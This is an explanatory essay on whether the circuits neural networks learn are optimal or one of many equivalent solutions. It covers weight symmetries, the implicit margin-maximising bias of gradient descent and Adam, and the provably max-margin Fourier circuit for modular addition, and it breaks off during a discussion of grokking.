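# Are the circuits that neural networks learn optimal, or one of many solutions that would work equally well?

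## What would it mean for a learned circuit to be optimal?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. It consists of simple units, the neurons, which sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Two common curves are tanh, an S-shape that runs from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With one input x and a single layer of n tanh neurons between input and output, the whole network is

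u(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙx + bₙ) + s

Training starts with random weights and measures the network's error on a set of examples as one number, the training loss. Gradient descent then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats this many times. The order of the examples is usually random too. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

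Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers in this field look for circuits, which are the connected components of a network that carry out a given task. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced one such circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of its neurons respond to curves at one orientation. Positive weights, arranged along the arc, connect them to cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, and negative weights connect them to detectors of the opposite orientation. From these weights we can infer an algorithm, a procedure described without reference to particular weights or neurons. In this case, the algorithm is to check for short tangent pieces all along the arc.

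Training may settle on a circuit because it is the best one for the job, or it may arrive by chance at one of many that would have worked equally well. To tell which, we first have to specify what quantity makes one circuit better than another and at what level of description two circuits count as the same.

### Optimal for what?

An objective is the quantity used to rank solutions. Training loss is the obvious choice, since gradient descent works by lowering it. But large networks have many more weights than they need to fit their data, and many settings of those weights reach the same lowest loss, so training loss alone rarely identifies a single best solution. The objective could also include the size of the weights, as it does in many training recipes through weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. Other objectives rank solutions by the resources they use to run, such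 as the total activity of the neurons, or by their performance off-distribution, on kinds of input that were absent or very rare in training.

Which circuit is optimal depends on what is being minimized. Consider a network with one linear hidden neuron that must learn to multiply its input by 4. It multiplies the input first by w and then by a, so every pair of weights with wa = 4 has zero loss, including 1 and 4, 2 and 2, and 0.1 and 40. If the objective also includes the sum of the squared weights, 2 and 2 is best (tied with −2 and −2), with a total of 8, compared with 17 for 1 and 4. Now replace that sum with the squared activity of the hidden neuron plus the square of the second weight. If the training input is always 2, this equals (2w)² + a², and the best of the zero-loss pairs is about 1.41 and 2.83, with a total of 16, compared with 20 for 2 and 2.

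Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general version for two-layer linear networks, which apply one weight matrix W₁ and then another, W₂. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, because (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁. The hidden activity between the layers is therefore almost arbitrary if training loss is the only objective. For example, they chose weights for which the hidden responses to the items of a small classification task form the shape of an elephant, with the outputs still correct. Minimising the size of the weights fixes how similar the hidden responses to any two inputs are, leaving only the freedom to rotate or reflect the whole pattern. Minimising hidden activity together with the output weights also fixes the similarities, though at different values. Requiring the network to tolerate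 noise in its weights ties the hidden activity to the task, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs does not.

These are results about which solutions exist. They leave open which of them gradient descent reaches.

### The same at which level?

Two networks can match in their weights, in their internal activity, in their algorithm, or only in their input-output behaviour.

If a solution means a particular setting of the weights, it is always one of many that work equally well. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Neither does reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Three hidden tanh neurons have 3! = 6 orderings and 2³ = 8 patterns of sign flips, so 48 settings of the weights give the same function. For ten neurons, the number is about 3.7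 billion. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) re-proves a result, which goes back to Sussmann in 1992, that these are the only weight changes that preserve the function if no neuron is redundant. If some neurons are redundant, other changes are possible. For instance, two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases can divide their combined contribution in any proportion.

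ReLU networks have infinitely many equivalent weight settings even without redundant neurons, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that reordering the neurons in a layer preserves the output for any activation function, while this continuous rescaling fails for tanh. So a claim that training arrives at "the" circuit cannot sensibly be about raw weights.

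It is more interesting to compare networks by their internal activity. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 copies of a network with only two neurons and four weights, each from its own random start. The network is recurrent, so its activity feeds back into itself over time. It starts in the state (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. Some trained copies have a resting point near the target, some circle on a loop that runs near it, and others pass through it and then fade to zero. The loss depends only on the state at time 10, so how a network gets there and what it does afterward don't affect the loss. Neuroscientists also find that models of living neural circuits can produce the same result in different ways.

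Whether two networks run the same algorithm is harder to define, because algorithms can be more or less alike. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-built six solutions to the problem of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and compare it with the full sequence. The other two rely on counting, since a list of ten entries drawn from ten possible numbers is complete exactly when nothing repeats. Sun and Toneva wrote each solution as a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks scored above 96%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure based on internal activity gave an average match of 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting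 networks. So whether two sorting networks run the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes them. Sun and Toneva also build on an earlier finding that many circuits can implement the same algorithm and that one circuit can fit several algorithmic descriptions.

Input-output behaviour is the coarsest level, and even there the comparison depends on which inputs are used. Turner and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce a time interval. Two pulses arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network must emit a third after an equal wait. Some networks run through the same sequence of internal states during the wait between the first two pulses and the wait before the third, while others use a separate sequence for each. Their outputs agree for intervals within the trained range but differ beyond it, where one network that reused the same sequence emitted its pulse before the second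 input pulse had arrived.

### Why agreement between runs does not settle it

Training from many seeds can show whether different runs find the same circuit, but neither agreement nor disagreement between runs establishes whether a circuit is optimal.

Training runs can agree because they share a bias. Gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and those solutions aren't guaranteed to be good by another measure. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small ReLU network has to separate two classes of points in the plane. One class forms a single cloud on the left, and the other forms two clouds on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the single cloud. The paper proves that gradient descent, with unlimited data and vanishingly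 small steps, aligns every neuron with the horizontal axis whatever its starting direction, so every run ends with the same straight boundary. A simplified form of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, produces a bent boundary instead, which makes strictly fewer errors on new points under stated conditions on the clouds. The proof relies on a simplified loss and fixed output weights, but experiments without those restrictions showed the same contrast.

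The shared solution can also be fragile. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that for data in well-separated clusters, training leads to networks that classify new points well but change their answer after a small, well-aimed nudge to the input, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. The nudge depends only on the data distribution, so the same nudge works against every run. These networks nevertheless meet the first-order conditions for an optimum when ranked by margin, which is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer in the worst case.

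Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identified the mechanism in a closely related setting. Each neuron comes to represent an average of the cluster centres in its class. With k clusters, this shrinks the largest input change that the network can withstand by a factor of roughly √k, or about tenfold for 100 clusters. When the labels named the individual clusters, a network of the same type learned them separately and became as robust as the data allow, so the architecture was capable of the better solution.

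Disagreement between trained networks does not refute optimality either, because several solutions can tie for best, as they do in the two-neuron network. But it does not prove a tie. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, usually of 16 numbers, and varied only the starting weights. Every run they compared sorted perfectly at the training length. When they ablated (removed) the second attention layer, which moves information between positions in the list, accuracy stayed intact in some runs and fell to about zero in the others. Only the networks that needed both attention layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly. A longer list from the same range of numbers has smaller gaps between neighbouring values, and the networks that needed only one attention layer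 fail on sequences of consecutive integers even when the list is short.

Linear networks provide an example of the remaining combination, agreement on a true optimum. Braun and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Laurent and Brecht that every local minimum of the training loss is a global one unless the hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Any two runs that reach a minimum therefore give the same outputs on the training data, and no linear network can fit those data better.

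| | Best by the stated objective | Not the best |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | Linear networks (Braun and colleagues). Objective: training loss. Level: outputs on the training data. | Straight boundary where a bent one is better (Vasudeva and colleagues). Objective: errors on new points. Level: input-output behaviour. |
| **Runs differ** | Two-neuron network that rests, circles or passes through (Turner and colleagues). Objective: distance from the target at time 10. Level: internal activity. | Sorting with one attention layer or with two (Gatmiry and colleagues). Objective: accuracy on longer lists. Level: algorithm. |

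An example can move to a different cell when the specification changes. The sorting networks tie when they are ranked by accuracy at the training length, and the linear networks no longer have to agree when they are compared by hidden activity. Comparing seeds only compares learned solutions with one another, but a claim of optimality also concerns solutions that training never produced, so statistical tests of optimality need a sample of those too.

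### Universality and the spandrels of San Marco

Much of the expectation that separate training runs will produce the same circuits comes from Olah and colleagues. In 2020 they proposed three "speculative claims", one of which, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. (They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to.) They had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and smooth texture in four families of image classifier, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but called this evidence "anecdotal". They warned that finding correlated neurons would not be enough to establish universality, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector fire on many of the same pictures. That would require finding the same features across several layers of several models, connected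 by the same pattern of weights.

Universality is the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time. But even if networks do learn similar circuits, those circuits could be far from the best available.

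Biologists have already argued over whether one can infer that a trait is optimal from the fact that it exists. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) criticized the habit of splitting an organism into traits and explaining each as an optimal design. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that inevitably form where a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that a viewer might think the spaces were made to hold them.

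Their deeper complaint was that no evidence could count against the claim that traits are optimal. If a trait turned out to be badly designed for one purpose, biologists proposed another purpose or called the defect a trade-off with some other trait. Anyone who calls a circuit optimal without first naming the objective can do the same. If another circuit is more accurate, they can say that theirs has smaller weights, less activity, or some advantage nobody has measured yet.

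Gould and Lewontin also had examples for both rows of the table. On windy Bahamian coasts, populations of the land snail *Cerion* evolve white, thick, squat shells. The shells can become white in two ways, thick in two ways and squat in three, and all twelve combinations occur. Gould and Lewontin saw no point in looking to optimal design, rather than history, to explain why different islands have different combinations. This shows only that nobody had grounds to rank the twelve combinations, which is a weaker claim than that all twelve work equally well.

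They treated recurrence as evidence of good design in one case but not in another. They attributed the regular scaling of brain size with body size across the major vertebrate groups to good design, because it was too repeatable to be much else. But they followed the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher in treating a ribbed pattern that recurs in molluscs and brachiopods as mostly a by-product of how shells grow. In some clams that live buried in sediment, the pattern appears as colouring that nothing can see.

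## Does gradient descent maximise anything beyond fit to the data?

In the earlier example of a network that must multiply its input by 4 through two weights in series, the starting weights determine which of the many zero-loss pairs gradient descent reaches. If the steps are very small, the difference between the squares of the two weights stays constant during training. A run that starts from 1 and 1 therefore ends at 2 and 2, the positive pair with the smallest sum of squares. A run that starts from 3 and 1 ends at about 3.11 and 1.29, whose squares sum to 11.3 instead of 8.

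In this task, the implicit bias of gradient descent favours small weights only if training starts from suitable ones. In classification the influence of the starting weights can fade away, and there is a known quantity that training tends to increase, the margin. (A rival account holds that training favours whichever solutions take up the most weight space.)

### The margin of a linear classifier

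Suppose that every example x has a label y, either +1 or −1, and that a classifier with weights w predicts the sign of the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The number y(w·x) is positive if the prediction is right, and the margin is its smallest value over the data:

γ(w) = minₙ yₙ(w·xₙ)

Doubling w doubles the margin without changing any predictions. To compare classifiers, we therefore divide the margin by the size of the weights, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂²). The result is the normalised margin γ(w)/‖w‖, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

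If the data are two examples, (2, 1) labelled plus and (−2, −1) labelled minus, the weights (1, 0) classify both correctly with a normalised margin of 2. The weights (2, 1)/√5 also classify both correctly, with the largest possible margin, √5 or about 2.24.

The logistic loss for an example with margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This loss shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so training with it keeps the weights growing. Both examples move the weights in the direction (2, 1). A run that starts at (1, 0) passes through (3, 1), (5, 2) and (7, 3), and its normalised margin rises from 2 to 2.214, 2.228 and 2.232. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 1,100 steps to reach (3, 1), 160,000 to reach (5, 2) and 24 million to reach (7, 3).

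In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a linear classifier can separate the data and gradient descent takes small enough steps, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest normalised margin, wherever training starts.

The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. Once the weights are large, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. An example with margin 5 counts about 150 times as much as an equally large one with margin 10. When the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin still move the weights, so the weights become a weighted sum of those examples, which characterises the max-margin classifier. Losses with heavier, polynomial tails don't have this effect.

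Convergence to the maximum margin can be very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the remaining gap in the margin may shrink only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that gap can then require squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

### What carries over to networks

The theory extends most easily to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. If θ stands for all the weights together and qₙ(θ) for the amount by which the right answer to example n outscores the best wrong one, the normalised margin is

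γ̄(θ) = minₙ qₙ(θ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ

An explicit penalty on the size of the weights can lead to a large margin. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Regularization Matters* that when λ‖θ‖² is added to the logistic loss, the normalised margin of the global minimiser approaches the largest that the architecture allows as λ goes to zero. Roughly, the total to be minimised is exp(−γ̄‖θ‖ᴸ) + λ‖θ‖². A network with a larger normalised margin can reach the same loss with smaller weights, so its penalty is smaller. The theorem holds for any depth and width. This is why Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, could use the max-margin network as a stand-in for the trained one when they studied modular addition.

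But this applies to global minimisers, and training may not find one. Wei and colleagues proved that training does find one, but only for two-layer networks of infinite width, under a form of gradient descent that keeps re-randomising a tiny fraction of the neurons.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, dropped the penalty and studied training under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For the exponential loss, they replaced the smallest qₙ in the formula with the logarithm of 1/loss, which gives a smoothed version of the normalised margin. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, this smoothed margin never decreases, and its difference from the true margin shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

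Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights for which every qₙ is at least 1. Lyu and Li also proved that any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the first-order conditions for that problem, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These are the constrained counterpart of a zero slope, which is found at a mountain pass as well as a hilltop. The theorem therefore shows that training increases the margin, but leaves open whether it reaches the largest margin, or even a local maximum. Lyu and Li noted that, without further assumptions, it is easy to construct cases where it does not.

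Networks also fall short of the maximum margin because training is finite. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on handwritten digits. After 10,000 passes through the data, its normalised margin was about 0.00018 with a constant step size and about 0.0012 when they enlarged the step size as the loss fell. The constant-step run had therefore reached less than a sixth of a margin that the network could attain. Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network from the same large starting weights with and without the penalty. Training error hit zero within 50 steps, but after 20,000 steps the run without the penalty had a smaller margin and lower test accuracy, and its neurons still responded to largely the same examples as at the start.

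Most practical networks aren't homogeneous. Even a two-layer ReLU network stops being homogeneous if you add a bias to its output, because multiplying all the weights and biases by 10 multiplies this bias by 10 but the rest of the output by 100. The bias therefore matters less as the weights grow. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the theory to networks that come to resemble a homogeneous one in this way. The normalised margin of the homogeneous counterpart stays above a positive bound, and training approaches points that nearly satisfy the first-order conditions. As with homogeneous networks, training may push the margin up without maximising it.

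### A network that stops at half the best margin

The gap exists even with two neurons and two examples. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) considers a ReLU network with two hidden neurons and the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled positive. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the second starts inactive on both. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every example receives no gradient, so the second neuron never changes and the first has to fit both inputs. The inputs pull its weights in opposite horizontal directions, so it ends up pointing straight up, along the small vertical component they share. To give both inputs a score of 1, it needs incoming weights of (0, 2) and an outgoing weight of 2, a sum of squares of 8.

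Two neurons, each aimed directly at one of the inputs, can do the same job with a sum of about 3.88. Training reached a normalised margin of 0.125, when 0.258 was possible. The trained solution isn't even a local optimum, because turning the first neuron slightly towards one input, shrinking it a little and switching on the second neuron for the other input lowers the sum.

If each neuron instead starts active on a different input, again with positive outgoing weights, training reaches the optimum. The random seed determines whether the network ends up with one working neuron or two, and only the two-neuron circuit is optimal by normalised margin. If all starting directions and signs are equally likely, the bad start has a probability of about 0.6%. The shortfall it causes has no upper limit, because the single neuron needs larger weights the closer the two inputs come to pointing in opposite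 directions. However, the bad start also becomes rarer as they do.

Vardi and colleagues also found cases where training does better. Fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, in the limit, every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example. The idle neuron violates this condition because its weights become negligible compared with the growing neuron's.

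With enough neurons, some should always be available to take up a useful direction. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) makes this precise for networks with infinitely many hidden neurons whose starting weights cover all directions. If training converges, the limit has the largest margin of all such networks. It is not known whether training always converges. The theorem also requires a smoother activation than ReLU, such as its square, though a partial version covers ReLU under stronger assumptions. The main theorem gives no estimate of how many neurons or steps are enough.

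### Which margin?

The sum of squares is the natural measure of weight size for plain gradient descent, but engineers train most large networks with other optimisers, such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent magnitude, so that all the weights move at similar speeds. In the example with (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the first component of the gradient is always twice the second. Adam cancels this factor, so the two weights grow equally and their direction drifts to (1, 1). When weight size is measured by the sum of squares, this direction has a normalised margin of 2.12, which is worse than gradient descent achieves. But its margin is the best possible if we fix the size of the largest weight instead.

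Changing the architecture can have the same kind of effect. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, each input has its own pair of weights in series, and their product replaces the single weight. The gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so large products grow faster than small ones. From almost any start, gradient descent on this network drifts to the direction (1, 0), because the first input is the larger of the two. That direction is the best one for a fixed sum of the absolute values of the products.

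| Direction | Sum of squares fixed at 1 | Largest weight fixed at 1 | Sum of absolute values fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), by gradient descent | **2.24** | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| (1, 1), by Adam | 2.12 | **3** | 1.5 |
| (1, 0), by gradient descent on a diagonal network | 2 | 2 | **2** |

All three classifiers fit the data perfectly, and each has the largest margin by one of the three measures. The classifier (1, 0) puts all its weight on one input, and training diagonal networks typically favours classifiers that use few inputs. Training linear convolutional networks with full-width filters favours functions made up of few waves, as long as it finds the global optimum.

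Chizat and Bach showed that training only the output layer of a wide network, with the hidden layer fixed at random values, maximises a different margin from training both layers. In their two-dimensional experiments, training only the output layer produced smooth decision boundaries, while training both layers produced boundaries made of straight pieces.

Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, for deep networks, Adam tends to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising the largest-weight margin. Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a unit, does the same for a margin based on how much each matrix can stretch its input. Both results assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the learning rate, which sets the step size, decays quickly.

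The result for Adam does not hold with the constant or slowly decaying learning rates that are more common in practice. In a second paper, *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) considered linear networks with three or more layers and a constant learning rate. They proved that when each layer has a single neuron, no fixed measure of weight size takes the place of the sum of squares. For wider networks, they ruled out all convex measures, including the squares of all the usual ones. On one dataset of two points, different starting weights lead to a continuous range of final directions.

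The cause is Adam's running average. Under these learning rates, the gradients shrink about as fast as the average discounts older ones, so the early part of the run permanently affects the relative step sizes of the different weights. Each run still tends to increase a margin, but how much each weight counts in that margin depends on the run's history. If the margin is defined differently in each run, maximising it can't explain why separate runs would agree. The proof applies to the limit of endless training on the full dataset, and runs in practice stop long before that.

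The theorem by Wei and colleagues doesn't transfer directly to AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay built in, because weight decay in AdamW doesn't act like a penalty on the sum of squares. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li showing that, for smooth models, AdamW's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the largest weight.

### The same function can train differently

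Even within one architecture, training depends on how the weights express a function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, studied this in transformers, which compute how strongly one position in a text draws on another by multiplying a query matrix with a key matrix. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every prediction unchanged, but it halves the gradient of the query matrix and doubles that of the key matrix. The original and rescaled models would stay equivalent only if the optimiser took a step twice as large in the rescaled query matrix, where the gradient is half as large. Kim proved that no standard optimiser does this when both models use the same learning rate.

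A single step of Adam can give two equivalent models different outputs. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs their product ab, and its loss is (ab)²/2. One run starts at (1, 1) and another at (10, 0.1), so both outputs are 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step subtracts 0.01 from every weight, and the outputs become 0.980 and 0.899.

Kim also tested the effect on a language model with 124 million parameters. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a half-trained model by factors that grew from layer to layer, which barely changed its loss at the moment training resumed. By the end of training, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for text, was 3.78 points higher than an unedited copy's. Periodically rebalancing the pairs reduced the difference to less than 0.02. Without artificial rescaling, rebalancing made almost no difference, so ordinary training may rarely produce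 imbalances large enough to matter. Kim compared perplexity rather than internal mechanisms, so the experiment does not show whether the edited model also learned different circuits.

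## Is the circuit learned for modular addition the best available?

Training tends to raise a network's margin, but the theorems don't establish how close the margin gets to the maximum. For modular addition, we can calculate the maximum and compare it with what networks learn. This task provides the strongest case that a learned circuit is optimal.

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 gives 2, because the count returns to 0 after 6. A network trained on this task receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p, written (a + b) mod p. Researchers usually choose a prime number for p. There are p² possible input pairs, and for each pair the network scores all p possible answers.

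### Adding with waves

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained on modular addition and found that it had learned a geometric algorithm, as Morwani and colleagues recount. The algorithm places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. A large enough network could also solve the task by memorising the p² answers.

The algorithm uses a whole number k, the frequency. It first turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. As a runs from 0 to p − 1, each coordinate traces a wave that repeats k times. The same happens to b. The network then multiplies these values in pairs and combines the products, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the point that belongs to a + b. Sums larger than p need no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.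 Finally, each candidate answer c receives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Any k from 1 to p − 1 works when p is prime, but k and p − k give the same scores, so there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies.

Morwani and colleagues studied a simpler network than a transformer. It has one hidden layer with quadratic activations, so each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the sum. Two such neurons can compute a product, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The score above expands into four products, so eight neurons are enough for one frequency.

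### The best mixture for a seven-hour clock

A network can also add the scores from several frequencies. For p = 7 there are three frequencies, and we can give them strengths that sum to one. The table shows how far the right answer outscores a wrong one, depending on how many hours apart the two answers are on the clock.

| Distance of the wrong answer | Frequency 1 only | Frequency 2 only | Frequency 3 only | All three equally |
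|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.38 | 1.22 | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| 2 hours | 1.22 | 1.90 | 0.38 | 1.17 |
| 3 hours | 1.90 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

A single wave has a margin of 1 − cos(2π/7), or 0.38. Its frequency only changes which wrong answers come closest. An equal mixture of two waves has a margin of 0.80, and an equal mixture of all three has 7/6, or 1.17.

No other mixture does as well as one with equal strengths. Each wave has an average lead of 7/6 over the six wrong answers, so every mixture has that average too. The smallest lead cannot exceed the average, and it equals the average only if all the leads are the same, which requires equal strengths.

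The advantage of mixing waves is much greater for larger p. With p = 53, one wave and an equal mixture of all 26 waves both give the correct answer to every question, but the single wave has a margin of 0.007 and the mixture has a margin of 1.02, about 145 times as large.

### From the example to a proof

The example compares only circuits made of waves. Morwani and colleagues proved that no other weights do better, if the network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons and the training data include all p² questions.

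They measure weight size with an unusual norm, called L₂,₃. For each neuron, they take the square root of the sum of its squared weights, incoming and outgoing, and cube the result. The norm is the cube root of the total over all neurons. The cube matches how a neuron's output grows with its weights. Each neuron squares its input and then multiplies by its outgoing weights, so doubling all its weights multiplies its output by 8. A limit on this norm therefore acts like the rule that the strengths sum to one. Several neurons with the same pattern of weights as a single neuron can replace it without changing the output or the norm.

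The proof uses what Morwani and colleagues call a certificate pair, a network and a weighting of the training examples that together meet two conditions. The weighting includes only examples on which the network's margin is smallest, and no network of the same size has a larger average margin under that weighting. A rival network's minimum margin can't exceed its weighted average, which can't exceed the first network's weighted average. That average equals the first network's minimum margin, so no network of the same size has a larger minimum margin. For modular addition, the proof weights all p² questions equally.

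The remaining step is to find the network with the best average. This is hard because the margin compares the right answer's score with the highest wrong score, and which wrong answer scores highest depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues replaced the highest wrong score with the average wrong score, as in the p = 7 argument. This can make the margin look larger but never smaller, and it splits the total into separate contributions from each neuron.

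We can write any list of p weights as a sum of waves, its Fourier transform. Each neuron has three such lists, one for a, one for b and one for the answers. Its contribution is a sum with one term per frequency, and each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three lists. If a neuron splits its squared weights evenly between two frequencies, each term is (½)^1.5, or 0.35, of what a single frequency would give, and the two together reach only 71%. The best neuron therefore has a single frequency, equally strong in all three lists. The shifts of its two input waves add up to the shift of its output wave.

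With eight such neurons for each frequency, the network has 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 24 for p = 7 and 280 for p = 71. All wrong answers have equal scores in this network, so replacing the highest wrong-answer score with the average changed nothing, and the certificate is complete. The largest possible normalised margin is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

The certificate also restricts every other network that reaches this margin. Such a network can contain only neurons of the best kind, and it must score the right answer above every wrong answer by the same amount across all questions. Its scores for each question are therefore equal except for a spike at the right answer. A spike is a sum of waves of every frequency at equal strength, and each neuron supplies only one frequency, so the network must use them all. Networks that reach this margin can still differ, for example, in the shifts of individual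 waves and in how many neurons share a frequency.

### A lookup table and other tasks

Morwani and colleagues also built a circuit that fits the data without waves, a lookup table with two neurons for each question. The first neuron has a weight of 1 for its own a and 1 for its own b, and the second has 1 and −1. The difference of their squares is 4 for that pair and zero for all others. This needs 2p² neurons, or 10,082 for p = 71. With each neuron's weights scaled as favourably as possible, the lookup table's normalised margin is 46% of the maximum for p = 7 and 17% for p = 71. It is as accurate as the wave circuit but needs larger weights for the same confidence.

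The method of proof also works for other tasks. In sparse parity, the input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the network must find the product of a few of them. The max-margin network ignores the irrelevant positions and gives equal weight to the relevant ones. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem on modular addition to sums of more than two numbers. The width that the theorem requires quadruples with each additional number.

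Morwani and colleagues also considered finite groups, which are sets of operations that one can carry out in succession, such as the ways of shuffling five cards. A representation of a group turns each operation into a matrix, so that carrying out one operation after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Representations play the role that frequencies play in modular addition. For shuffles of up to five objects, each neuron of the optimal network uses one representation, and every representation appears except the trivial one. For some other groups, only a subset appears. Maximising the margin therefore leads a network to use every available component only on some tasks.

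### Does training get there?

Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, using a small penalty on the L₂,₃ norm. They doubled the learning rate ten times to speed up late training, when the gradient becomes tiny. The margin approached the theoretical maximum, nearly every neuron ended with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies.

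The spread across all frequencies is, alone, weak evidence that training optimised anything. If each of the 500 neurons had a random frequency, the chance that any of the 35 frequencies went unused would be less than 1 in 50,000. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found all 11 frequencies in a ReLU network trained on p = 23, but that network had 512 neurons, so random choice would almost certainly cover them all too. The measured margin is better evidence, because it depends on how evenly the total strength is divided among the frequencies, and random choice would leave some stronger than others.

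He and colleagues also explain why neurons settle on single frequencies well before the margin is near its maximum. While the weights are small, lowering the loss is nearly the same as raising the average lead of the right answer, which single-frequency neurons do best. But the average lead is the same for every mixture of waves, as the p = 7 example shows, so this early stage of training does not favor using all the frequencies.

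Some networks use only a few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports 6 to 8 significant frequencies in recurrent networks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on p = 31 rely on only a few of the 15 available frequencies. These networks could probably have had larger margins with more frequencies, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the average margin of trained networks grows with the number of frequencies they learned. However, about log p frequencies are enough for correct answers.

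### Weight decay after the task is solved

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tracked the number of frequencies during training. He trained three two-layer transformers from different seeds on addition modulo 53, using half of the 2,809 questions for training and half for testing. The networks showed grokking, meaning that test accuracy stayed near chance long after they had memorised the training questions, and then jumped. All three had perfect test accuracy by epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

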